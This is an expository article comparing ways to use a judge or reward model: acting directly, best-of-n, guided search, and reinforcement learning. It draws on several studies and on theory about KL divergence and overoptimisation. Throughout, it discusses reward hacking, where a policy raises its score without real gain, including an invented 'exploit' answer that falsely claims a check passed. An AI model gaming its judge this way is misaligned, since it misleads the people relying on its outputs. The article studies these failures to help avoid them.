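# Using a judge model directly as a policy versus training a policy against it

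## What a judge is and the four ways to use one

In work on large language models, a judge is any model that scores or ranks answers. Judges became common because people usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives this as one reason developers collect comparisons and fit a model to them instead of paying for more hand-written examples.

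A developer can use a judge as it is, for instance to pick among another model's answers, or use its scores as the reward for training. The choice affects both the cost and how much harm the judge's mistakes do. The mistakes matter because a method that optimizes for high scores favors answers the judge overrates as well as good ones.

A policy is whatever produces the answers. Formally, given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible answer y. A language model is a policy, and so is a model combined with a selection procedure. For example, a program that samples ten answers from a model and returns one also assigns a probability to every possible answer, even though nobody has trained the program itself. Answers include actions, such as a click on a web page or a move in a game. The starting policy is the policy before any selection or training with the judge. Papers also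 call it the reference, base or initial policy.

True quality is the property a judge is meant to estimate, such as the correctness of a mathematics answer or readers' considered preference for a short story. Nobody can look up the quality of a story, so experimenters often use a stronger judge, called the gold judge, as a stand-in for true quality in experiments on a weaker one. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, did this for creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one, and froze it as the gold judge. They then trained smaller judges, of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on its verdicts. The gold judge agreed with the votes on only 79% of held-out pairs, so readers will not necessarily prefer the stories of a policy that scores higher with it.

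### Kinds of judge

The most common judge is the reward model, which outputs one number for a whole answer. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the output layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a score, so it can no longer write text.

A prompted language model keeps its output layer. The user gives it instructions, a question and two answers, and asks for a verdict. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces an influential prompt of this type. It instructs the model to give a short explanation and then vote for A, B or a tie, without letting length or order of presentation influence the result. Lambert notes that such judges tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on judging benchmarks. Training them specifically as judges helps a good deal. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments,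 a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons before its verdict agreed with the gold judge on 60.0% of pairs off the shelf and on 83.2% after reinforcement learning.

For long reasoning, a process reward model scores each step of an unfinished answer. Usually, annotators mark every step of a worked solution as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict the mark. Lambert points out that the mark rates the step itself, not the solution's chance of success, so a valid step that leads nowhere useful still gets a good mark. Math-Shepherd, described in *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), is also called a process reward model, but it scores a step by how likely the solution is to reach the correct final answer from there.

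Finally, exact checkers compare a final number with the known solution or run a program against tests. The main distinction, drawn by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, is that an exact check relies on a known answer or on execution, while the scores of reward models and prompted judges are proxies for what the developer wants. This distinction is a little less clear in practice, since a test suite covers only the cases its author thought of and a wrong program can pass it. Still, an exact checker leaves a policy far less room to raise its score without improving quality. Tasks like fiction or open-ended advice are harder because they have no such checker.

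### From comparisons to scores

Reward models learn from pairs, and the usual bridge from pairs to numbers is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every answer a score r. The probability that an annotator picks answer A over answer B is then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Answers with equal scores split the votes evenly. A lead of one point wins 73% of them and a lead of two points 88%.

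Fitting runs the formula in reverse. The developer has a set of prompts, each with an answer that the annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected, and adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the model scores both answers alike, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly change its weights the most. Liu and colleagues show that if the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer, minimizing this loss reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

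The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five to every score leaves the fit unchanged, so a reward of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the data also do not fix a common zero across prompts. This does no harm when picking a favourite answer, which requires only that the scores put the answers in the right order. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, call this requirement order consistency. They note that a plain classifier, trained to label chosen answers good and rejected ones bad, can also meet it and often does better when the annotations are noisy. Reinforcement learning is more demanding because it also responds to the size of the gaps between scores.

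A comparison also leaves out the annotator's reason. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious, so a reward model could fit that pair by rewarding length. Length bias is well documented. Sun and van der Schaar cite findings that users favour longer answers and that reward models learn the same bias. A policy that raises its score through such errors, with no gain in true quality, exploits the judge, which many papers call reward hacking.

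### KL divergence

Every use of a judge moves probability from some answers to others. The standard measure of the move is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a new policy P and a starting policy Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y) / Q(y)),

summed over all possible answers y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a task has only two outcomes, right and wrong, and the starting policy is right 20% of the time. A new policy that is right half the time has a KL divergence from the starting policy of 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8), or 0.223 nats. A policy that is always right has a divergence of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. A policy that is never right has a divergence of ln(1/0.8), exactly the same as the policy that is right half the time. KL divergence therefore measures how far a policy has moved, but not whether it has improved.

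The order of the two policies matters. Swapping them in the first calculation changes the result to 0.193. Work on training with a judge normally puts the new policy first, as above. Lambert explains that the measure then grows large when the new policy puts a lot of probability on answers that the starting policy almost never gave. The measure also applies to selection procedures such as best-of-n, which has its own simple KL formula.

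### Four uses

The simplest way to use a judge is to give its model the task itself. The model reads a description of the task and the history so far, and outputs the next action. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) call this direct policy modelling in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*. A reward model cannot write out an action, because the layer that generates text has been removed, but it can choose one if there are few enough possible actions to score each one.

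In best-of-n, the starting policy still writes the answers. It samples n of them, the judge scores each, and the program returns the highest-scoring answer. Neither model's weights change. Lambert mentions that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which run extra computation on each query, often use related techniques.

Guided search uses the judge before the answer is finished. Some methods work token by token, combining the judge's score for each candidate next token with the language model's probability for it. Others generate several candidate next steps, keep those that score best and continue from there. Wu reports that early token-level methods were slow because they called the judge for every candidate token at every position; later designs score all the candidates in one pass. Another problem is that a reward model trained on complete answers has no training on partial ones, so some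 work discussed by Sun and van der Schaar fits Bradley-Terry models to partial sequences.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the judge scores them, and an optimiser makes the better-scoring answers more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely. The loop then repeats with the updated policy. Training usually includes a penalty for KL divergence from a frozen copy of the starting policy.

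| Use | What changes | When the cost falls | What the judge has to handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the judge to act | the prompt | at every answer: one call to the judge's model | the task itself |
| Best-of-n | the selection | at every answer: n answers to write and score | whole answers from the starting policy |
| Guided search | the decoding | at every answer: repeated scoring as the text grows | partial answers |
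| Reinforcement learning | the weights | mostly in advance; afterwards one ordinary answer per query | answers from a policy that keeps changing |

The last column matters because developers normally test a judge on a fixed set of pairs, while in reinforcement learning the pairs change. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that write out their reasoning before a verdict with judges that give the verdict at once. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on the fixed test set. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained against the judge that answered at once reached a higher peak gold rating. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reasoning. It does show that a judge's accuracy on a test set does not reliably predict its value as a training reward.

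Some methods fall between these four. A developer can run best-of-n over many prompts and fine-tune the starting policy on the winners, which moves the extra computation from each answer to training. The judge can also write a critique that the policy uses to revise its answer. Wu treats this as a separate stage and cites studies in which general models, especially smaller ones, struggled to correct themselves without outside feedback.

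### Three senses of surpassing a judge

The claim that a trained policy has surpassed its judge can mean several things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

(a) The policy acts better than the judge model does when that model acts directly. This is the easiest sense to satisfy, since a model may recognise progress on a task that it cannot carry out. Klissarov and colleagues compared GPT-4o, acting directly, with policies trained on the preferences of open models. They used web tasks, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and simulated robot control. GPT-4o matched the trained policies on the web tasks and did worse on the others. GPT-4o was not one of the judges, but it was more capable than they were, which makes the result stronger.

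(b) A single answer from the trained policy beats best-of-n from the starting policy with the same judge. Both sides now use the judge, so the comparison shows what training added over selection. The claim needs a value of n, because a policy might beat the best of four answers but lose to the best of sixty-four. It also needs a measure, because a policy can win on the judge's score but lose on true quality.

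(c) The policy's answers are better than the judge's scores can reliably show, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), for example, all the policies ended up with nearly the highest possible score from the judges that trained them. Scores from a larger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, revealed severe reward hacking in the policies trained with non-reasoning judges, while the policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept improving, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

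Reasoning judges did better in that study but mostly worse in Raychev and colleagues' work, and the disagreement is unresolved. Training length may explain part of it. Raychev and colleagues' main curves stop at about 460 steps, before the point where the scores of the other study's policies began to rise sharply, although a step may not represent the same amount of training in both. The two studies also used different gold judges.

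### The running example

A small invented example lets us compare the methods on equal terms. For one prompt, the starting policy and the judge behave as follows.

| Kind of answer | How often the starting policy gives it | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 0.9 | 1 |
| Ordinary wrong answer | 79.9% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0 |

The exploit is a wrong answer with some feature that the judge overrates, perhaps a confident statement that the result has passed a check. The judge is excellent by ordinary standards, misranking only 1 in 800 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer from the starting policy. Someone who inspected a hundred sampled answers would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the exploit, even though it gets the highest score of any answer.

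## Asking the judge to do the task itself

The running example specifies how the judge scores each kind of answer, but not how often the judge's model would answer the prompt correctly itself. A model that ranks answers almost perfectly might solve the problem 5% or 60% of the time. Measuring this rate requires no training, and the result affects every later choice, so it is a sensible first test.

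The test only works for judges that can generate outputs. A language model can switch from judging to acting when given a different prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a setup in which one model chooses the action, predicts the next state and supplies the reward, with a different prompt for each job. A reward model can at best pick from a short list of actions, and a proof checker can verify a proof but not find one.

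### Running the test

The developer has both the judge's model and the starting policy do a few hundred tasks of the kind the finished system will face, under the same conditions, and then scores the true quality of the results using an exact checker, human readers or a gold judge. The judge under test should not do the scoring, because a model that makes a mistake when answering may well miss the same mistake when judging.

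Comparing the two models on a small sample can be misleading. Suppose the starting policy is right 20% of the time, as in the running example, and the judge's model is right 35% of the time. With 20 answers from each, the standard error of the difference is about 14 percentage points, nearly as large as the 15-point gap. With 200 answers from each, it falls to 4.4 points.

If the judge model does the task better than the starting policy, the developer can use it as the policy. If it is too slow or expensive to run on every query, the developer can train a smaller model to imitate its answers, a form of distillation. If the judge model does the task worse than the starting policy, it may still be useful as a judge, because recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap.

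*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that language models are often better at answering instructions than at telling good answers from bad ones. The paper adds that comparing two answers can take a model more computation than writing one, since it has to read both first.

### Web pages, games and a robot arm

Klissarov and colleagues ran a similar test in four environments. MiniWob-Hard has five web tasks that earlier systems had done badly on, including ticking checkboxes and playing tic-tac-toe. In Wordle, the player uses coloured hints about each letter to guess a hidden word, which in this test was one of 200. NetHack games are long, and each has a new map that the player sees only in part. In MetaWorld, a simulated robot arm opens a drawer, plays soccer and sweeps an object into a target, and the model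 sees only camera images.

GPT-4o acted directly as the policy, with a prompt containing the task, the episode history and some worked examples. It had to reason step by step, check its chosen action for problems, and revise it. Combining these techniques worked better than using any one alone, so a judge that acts badly on a first, simple prompt is worth testing again with a fuller one.

For the other side of the comparison, the researchers used smaller open models as judges, Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images. A judge compared two moments from recorded episodes and picked the one that showed more progress, or neither. They fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to these choices, counting "neither" as half a vote for each moment. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores, with no reward from the environment.

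GPT-4o matched the trained agents only on the web tasks. Klissarov and colleagues link this success to the size of the actions. An action on a web page, such as clicking a named element, is close to ordinary language, while a robot arm needs a stream of small numerical commands.

The judges' preferences, however, made good rewards. Agents trained on them averaged 89.9 across the environments, compared with 86.3 for agents trained on human-designed rewards, although the 89.9 reflects some extra training of the image judge for MetaWorld. For Wordle, the researchers also coded a near-optimal player and estimated how valuable each position was to it. The scores derived from the language model tracked those values almost perfectly. So a language model could identify the better of two Wordle positions, even though a more capable model played the game badly.

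Comparisons of this kind help because the reward learned from them increases with partial progress. In a small maze with a key and a locked door, the learned reward rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door. An agent trained on this reward reached a high success rate in far fewer steps than an agent rewarded only at the goal.

A model that does not understand the environment can be a bad judge as well as a bad player. On the MetaWorld sweeping task, agents trained on PaliGemma's preferences succeeded only 15% of the time until the researchers trained PaliGemma on about a hundred captioned images of the task. When they changed what the colours meant in Wordle, the language model's preferences correlated very poorly with the value of a position.

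### What the acting model lacked

To find out why GPT-4o chose actions poorly, Klissarov and colleagues tested its knowledge of the environments in two ways. In the first test, the model saw the current observation and an action, and had to choose between the true next observation and a random one. In the second, it saw two successive observations and had to pick the action that connected them. The model did relatively poorly on both tests, where guessing would be right half the time.

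In a harder version, the model had to write out the next observation. It was right 65% of the time on MiniWob-Hard, 28% in Wordle and 0% in NetHack. The researchers think this lack of knowledge may explain the failures in NetHack and MetaWorld. The explanation fits Wordle less well, and they suspect something else contributed there.

The probe also reveals a confound in the main comparison. A reinforcement learning agent can learn what GPT-4o did not know by repeatedly trying actions and seeing what follows, while GPT-4o had only its prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the whole difference comes from judging being easier than acting, because the trained agent also had practice. In NetHack, the setup further helped the trained agent by encouraging it to explore: it divided the judge's score by the cube of the number of times the agent had already seen the same observation in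 that episode.

Practice does not fully explain the results either, because the quality of the judging clearly mattered. The researchers let other agents practise in the same environments but extracted their rewards from language models in different ways. Asking the model for a score from 0 to 5 worked nearly as well as comparisons on the web tasks but fell well behind in NetHack. Measuring the similarity between an observation and a written description of the goal gave the worst results overall.

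A fairer test would also let the acting model learn from experience, though this did not always help older, smaller models. In *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making* (2025), conventional reinforcement learning succeeded every time in all three versions of a decision task, while Llama 3.1 8B could do worse than random choice when given feedback on its policy. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) describes a more structured approach, in which a language model with fixed weights writes a policy as a Python program, receives the program's returns and summary statistics, compares them with those of earlier attempts, and writes a new version.

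### Newer agents in NetHack

According to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests scoring low across the board*, GPT-4o was the best model in early tests on BALROG, a collection of games for language models, with 32% of the possible score overall but very poor results in NetHack. Its NetHack results are now out of date. Paglieri et al. (2025), who built the collection, also found in *BALROG* that several models played worse when they could see images of the game.

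BALROG changed how researchers measure progress in NetHack. Klissarov and colleagues had used the in-game score, which players can raise by killing monsters and collecting gold. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) points out that this score does not always reflect progress towards winning. BALROG instead uses the deepest level an agent reaches and its experience level to look up how often human players at that point went on to win.

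The best published episode on this measure had scored 20.6% before *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a log of everything that had happened and let them search it with code. The best of these agents reached 25.7% in a single game. When agents could keep the log over five consecutive games, the best episode reached 40.8%. All five games in a series used the same random seed, so an agent could benefit from remembering that particular dungeon as well as from learning to play better.

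In the same study, an agent acquired the knowledge that GPT-4o lacked. The agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5 model, was playing a puzzle game with undisclosed rules. It wrote a simulator of the game, replayed its past actions in the simulator, compared the predictions with the log, and corrected a rule it had got wrong.

On September 21, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes the run, which was apparently the first win by a language-model agent. In January, Kenny had written software by hand to connect various models to the game, but they struggled. This time Astra wrote the software itself, including helpers for tedious actions and files for its notes. It won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. It was allowed to consult outside material, including the game's source code.

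These results overturn the finding that language models cannot act well in NetHack. We cannot tell from them whether a policy trained on Astra's preferences would play better than Astra, because they measure only how well models play directly. They are also weak evidence about MetaWorld, where the model would have to control an arm from camera images and would have no source code to read.

### GPT-4 as teacher and as critic

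Sharma and colleagues studied answering chat requests, a task the judge was already good at. They used GPT-4 and Claude in two roles. As a teacher, each model wrote answers that a smaller student model learned to reproduce. As a critic, the same model picked the better of two answers, and the student learned from its choices.

The prompts were about 46,000 single-turn requests from ShareGPT, whose original answers came from the weaker GPT-3.5. The students were base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. A base model needs some instruction training before it can benefit from a critic, so students in the critic condition first imitated answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained on preferences for the other 90%. Students in the teacher-only condition imitated answers to all the prompts. This difference probably put the critic-trained students at little disadvantage, since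 Llama 7B improved only minimally when it imitated more than 10% of the answers.

For each preference pair, the researchers took one answer from the teacher and one from the student. This worked better than two answers from the student. They trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. DPO adjusts the policy π to reduce

−log σ( β · [ln(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))] ),

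where π₀ is the student after the imitation stage and β is a constant. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a new kind of score: β times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The pairs stay fixed, so the student never gets a verdict on the new answers it learns to write.

The test was AlpacaEval, in which an evaluator model compares a student's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The evaluator and the critic were the same model with the same prompt. This should favour critic training, which optimises for the evaluator's preferences.

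When students were first trained to imitate GPT-3.5, critic training then improved their win rates substantially, often by more than ten percentage points. But students that only imitated GPT-4 or Claude matched or beat those critic-trained students for every base model. When the strong model supplied both the initial answers and the judgments, critic training added little or nothing. Most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from pairing a weak teacher with a strong critic.

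The weakest student, Llama 7B, gained little from GPT-4's verdicts even with a weak teacher. To test whether its poor samples were the cause, the researchers swapped its preference data with Mistral 7B's. Llama 7B won 45.0% of comparisons after training on pairs built from its own answers and 47.6% after training on Mistral 7B's. Mistral 7B won 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama 7B's. The base model affected the win rate far more than the source of the pairs did.

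Using one model as teacher, critic and evaluator is a problem. GPT-4 may rate answers that resemble its own more highly, which would favour the students that imitated it. Sharma and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude and saw the same pattern, but Claude was then both the teacher and the evaluator. Ratings by people or by an unrelated model would be better evidence of quality.

The researchers also warn against extending the result to human feedback, which has well-documented benefits over imitating human answers. GPT-4 writes detailed answers as readily as it judges them. They reason that people asked to write thousands of answers often lack the time, knowledge or incentive to write very good ones, but still prefer detailed answers when they see them.

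### A bandit with 100 actions

To explain why imitation did so well, Sharma and colleagues built a bandit problem, in which a policy makes one choice and gets a reward for it. There were 100 possible actions. The teacher's choices clustered around the 80th percentile of true reward and the student's around the 40th. One policy imitated 500,000 of the teacher's actions. For the other, the researchers sampled 500,000 pairs of actions from the student, labelled each pair by true reward, and fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model r. They then computed the best policy for that reward, given a penalty for moving away from the student:

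π(a) ∝ π_student(a) · exp(r(a)/β), with β = 0.1.

The imitator earned the higher average reward, although its choices varied more. The critic-trained policy was better than the student but stayed far from the best actions.

The formula shows why. Suppose the reward model scores action A 0.4 above action B. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e⁴, or about 55. If the student chose A once for every 20 times it chose B, the trained policy chooses A 73% of the time. If the student chose A only once for every 10,000 times it chose B, the trained policy still chooses A only about 0.5% of the time. The reward model's score for A may also be wrong, because the model was trained on hardly any pairs containing such a rare action.

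A smaller β would push the policy harder towards high scores but also let it exploit errors in the learned reward. The better remedy is to start with a student that already samples good actions. Sharma and colleagues note that if the student's samples included actions above the 80th percentile, critic training could produce a better policy than imitating the teacher would.

### Why the two studies disagree

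In early 2024, GPT-4 wrote much better chat answers than a 7-billion-parameter student could, so the student improved a lot by copying them. GPT-4o played NetHack badly, so a policy that copied its moves would have learned to play badly too. This difference in the judges' skill at the task explains much of the disagreement between the two studies.

The rest comes from how often the students could do better than the teacher. An agent in a simulator can try things freely and will sometimes, by chance, find a better position than GPT-4o would have. A judge that recognises the improvement can then reinforce it. In the chat experiments, the better answer in a pair was presumably the teacher's most of the time, so the critic had few answers above the teacher's level to reward.

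A developer can check for this by looking at the tasks that the judge's model gets wrong. If the starting policy has a 20% chance of solving one of them, sixteen samples will include at least one correct answer 97% of the time. Imitating the judge's model would teach the policy the wrong answer to that task, but the model's verdicts might still pick out a correct one. If the chance is only 0.1%, sixteen samples will include a correct answer less than 2% of the time, and even a perfect judge would usually have no correct answer to select. The developer should also check that the judge prefers correct answers when they appear, because a model that could not solve a problem may not recognise the solution.

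Average accuracy can hide which tasks a weaker policy is able to solve. A judge's model that gets 60% of tasks right is clearly a better policy than one that gets 20% right, but the weaker policy may occasionally solve many of the 40% that the judge's model gets wrong. For the same reason, a judge that does the task no better than the policy, such as a labeller of the same size, can still be worth having.

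### Imitation and reward training on the same data

Sharma and colleagues changed both what the strong model supplied (answers or verdicts) and how the student learned. In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) kept the data the same and changed the learning method. They took 100,000 prompts with reference answers from each of two instruction datasets, TULU and INFINITY. One group of models learned to imitate the references word by word. Each model in the other group wrote eight answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning rewarded each answer for its similarity in meaning to the reference. They measured similarity by the cosine between the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text.

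The results below use the smaller of the two embedding models. AlpacaEval figures are win rates adjusted for answer length. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

| Model and dataset | Test | Before training | Imitation | Reward training | Imitation, then reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, INFINITY | AlpacaEval | 9.0 | 21.0 | 26.3 | 30.7 |
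| Qwen 32B, INFINITY | AlpacaEval | 6.0 | 37.1 | 35.9 | 45.3 |
| Llama 8B, INFINITY | AlpacaEval | 0.2 | 14.9 | 11.2 | 24.7 |
| Llama 8B, TULU | IFEval | 18.0 | 58.4 | 20.6 | 62.7 |

Wang and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that reward training consistently outperforms imitation. On AlpacaEval, reward training won in four of the six combinations of model and dataset with the smaller embedding model, and in five with the larger one. On IFEval, imitation won in four of the six with the smaller embedding model. The most robust result is that imitation followed by reward training beat imitation alone on AlpacaEval in all six combinations.

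The last row of the table fits the bandit example. Before training, Llama rarely followed explicit instructions, so there was little good behaviour for a reward to reinforce. Imitation taught it to follow them, and reward training then improved this slightly. Another likely factor is that similarity of meaning is a poor guide to whether an answer obeys a word limit.

The reward in this experiment measures how closely an answer's embedding matches the reference's, not a judge's opinion of quality, so an answer better than the reference earns nothing extra. The AlpacaEval gains therefore suggest that a model can learn more from the same references by training on its own answers. Sharma and colleagues' experiments used fixed pairs, so the student never trained on its own answers. Their results might have been more favourable to the critic if it had. However, reward training used considerably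 more computation than imitation.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher computes the probability that it would have written each token. Training then makes the student more like the teacher on the student's own text, so the student gets corrections on its own mistakes, including ones that never appear in the teacher's answers. Ordinary imitation reduces the KL divergence KL(teacher‖student), which penalises the student for missing things the teacher would write, whereas on-policy distillation usually reduces KL(student‖teacher), which penalises it for writing things the teacher would not. Both divergences reach zero when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, so neither method trains the student to become better than the teacher. To do that, the student needs the judge's verdicts on answers that the judge would not have written.

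## Picking the judge's favourite among many answers

Best-of-n is the simplest way to use a judge's verdicts on answers that its own model would not have written. The program samples n answers independently and returns the one the judge ranks highest, breaking ties at random, so the developer only has to choose n.

### What happens as n grows

In the running example, the exploit scores higher than a correct answer, and a correct answer scores higher than an ordinary wrong one. Best-of-n therefore returns a correct answer whenever the n samples include at least one correct answer and no exploit. The chance of this is

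0.999ⁿ − 0.799ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no sample is an exploit. The second subtracts the cases in which every sample is an ordinary wrong answer.

| n | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Exploit | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 79.9% | 0.1% | 0.42 |
| 4 | 58.8% | 40.8% | 0.4% | 0.66 |
| 24 | 97.2% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 0.0% | 9.5% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.0% | 63.2% | 0.96 |

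The chance of a correct answer peaks at n = 24 and then falls. Beyond about 1,600 samples, best-of-n does worse than a single answer from the starting policy. The judge's average score for the selected answer rises throughout, so a developer who tracked only that score would miss the decline. This overoptimisation also appears in experiments that check best-of-n with a gold judge.

The gains depend on the starting policy being right some of the time, because the judge can only pick from the answers the policy writes. Getting a 95% chance of at least one correct answer takes 14 samples when the policy is right 20% of the time, but about 30,000 when it is right once in 10,000 tries.

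The losses come from the judge's rare mistakes. An exploit that the starting policy writes once in 1,000 answers seldom appears among 24 samples, but it probably will among 1,000. On a harder prompt, exploits may appear before any correct answer does. If only one in 10,000 samples were correct and one in 1,000 were still an exploit, best-of-n would return a correct answer at most 3.5% of the time, at an n of about 950.

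### How far best-of-n moves the policy

The KL divergence between best-of-n and the starting policy has a simple formula, which follows from ranking the answers. Let u be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer, so that u = 0.9 means the 90th percentile. If no two answers tie and each answer is very rare, then u for a random answer from the starting policy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

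The best of n samples lies below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the winner's percentile is the derivative of this, n·uⁿ⁻¹. The starting policy's density is 1 everywhere, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. Putting this ratio into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du

= ln n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln u du

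= ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because the integral in the second line equals −1/n. The result is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 2.22 for n = 24 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Once n is large, multiplying it by ten adds only about 2.3 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. Their simplest counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the good output with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so its KL divergence from the starting policy can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

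The formula is inexact because real policies can produce the same answer twice. We can lay the possible answers along a line from 0 to 1 in order of score, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. Sampling an answer is then like picking a random point on the line and taking the answer whose stretch contains it. The formula measures how far best-of-n shifts the distribution of points. But shifts within a stretch don't change the answer, so the KL divergence between the distributions of answers is at most the value the formula gives.

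If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. Unless n is huge, it is therefore accurate for long answers, because any particular long text is extremely improbable. For a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was well above the true value even at n of about 20. If each kind of answer in the running example were a single text, the true KL divergence at n = 24 would be 1.59 nats, while the formula gives 2.22. Published plots of quality against KL divergence that use the formula therefore make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.

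### Win rate and the optimality result

A common measure of improvement is the win rate, the chance that the judge prefers an answer from the new policy to one from the starting policy, with a tie counting as half. For best-of-n it cannot exceed n/(n + 1). Suppose we draw n + 1 answers from the starting policy, give n of them to best-of-n and keep one as its opponent. Without ties, each answer is equally likely to score highest, so the opponent wins one time in n + 1. The limit is therefore 80% for n = 4 and 96% for n = 24. Ties lower the win rate. With the two equally likely outputs above, it never exceeds 75%, because the starting policy gives the good output half the time and best-of-n can then only tie.

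In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) asked which policy has the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. An answer's chance of beating the starting policy is its percentile u, so the task is to raise the average percentile as far as the KL divergence allows. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where a larger c allows a larger divergence. Best-of-n uses the factor n·uⁿ⁻¹, which has a similar shape.

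The win rates of best-of-n and the ideal policy always differ by less than one percentage point. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons and the ideal policy wins about 67.6%. So no trained policy can beat best-of-n by more than this at the same KL divergence when the same judge decides the comparisons. But training can go further from the starting policy, since reaching a KL divergence of 10 nats with best-of-n would take about 60,000 samples per prompt.

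The result assumes that scores never tie, and it uses the same judge to select the answers and to count the wins, so it doesn't cover the judge's errors. In the running example at n = 24, best-of-n has a win rate of 90% on the judge's scores and 89% on true quality. At n = 1,000, the win rates are 96% and 58%.

KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of unwanted change. Gui and colleagues found large differences in answer length that their KL estimates did not reflect. Some policies trained with DPO, or the similar method IPO, wrote answers nearly twice as long as before. A policy trained to imitate best-of-8 reached a comparable win rate with little change in length.

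Finally, the result does not account for the number of samples each method needs. Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with a rule that keeps sampling until an answer's score passes a fixed threshold. If one answer in four passes, this rule needs four samples on average and wins 87.5% of comparisons, compared with 80% for best-of-4. But its KL divergence is 1.39 nats, about the same as that of best-of-10, which wins 91%. The threshold rule therefore wins more often than best-of-n for the same average number of samples, but less often for the same divergence.

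### Choosing n when the judge makes mistakes

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed how n should depend on the judge's accuracy. They compare best-of-n with some better policy π* and bound the regret, which is the difference in average true quality. Two quantities matter. One is the judge's typical error ε, the square root of its mean squared error on the starting policy's answers. The other is coverage, C, the average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over answers y from the better policy, where π₀ is the starting policy. A large C means that the starting policy rarely writes what the better policy would. For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, the bound is

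regret ≤ C · ln(1/ε)/n + ε · √n.

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second term rises, because a larger sample is more likely to include an answer that the judge badly overrates. The sum is smallest when n is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), so it is worth drawing more samples when the judge is more accurate or when the starting policy rarely finds good answers.

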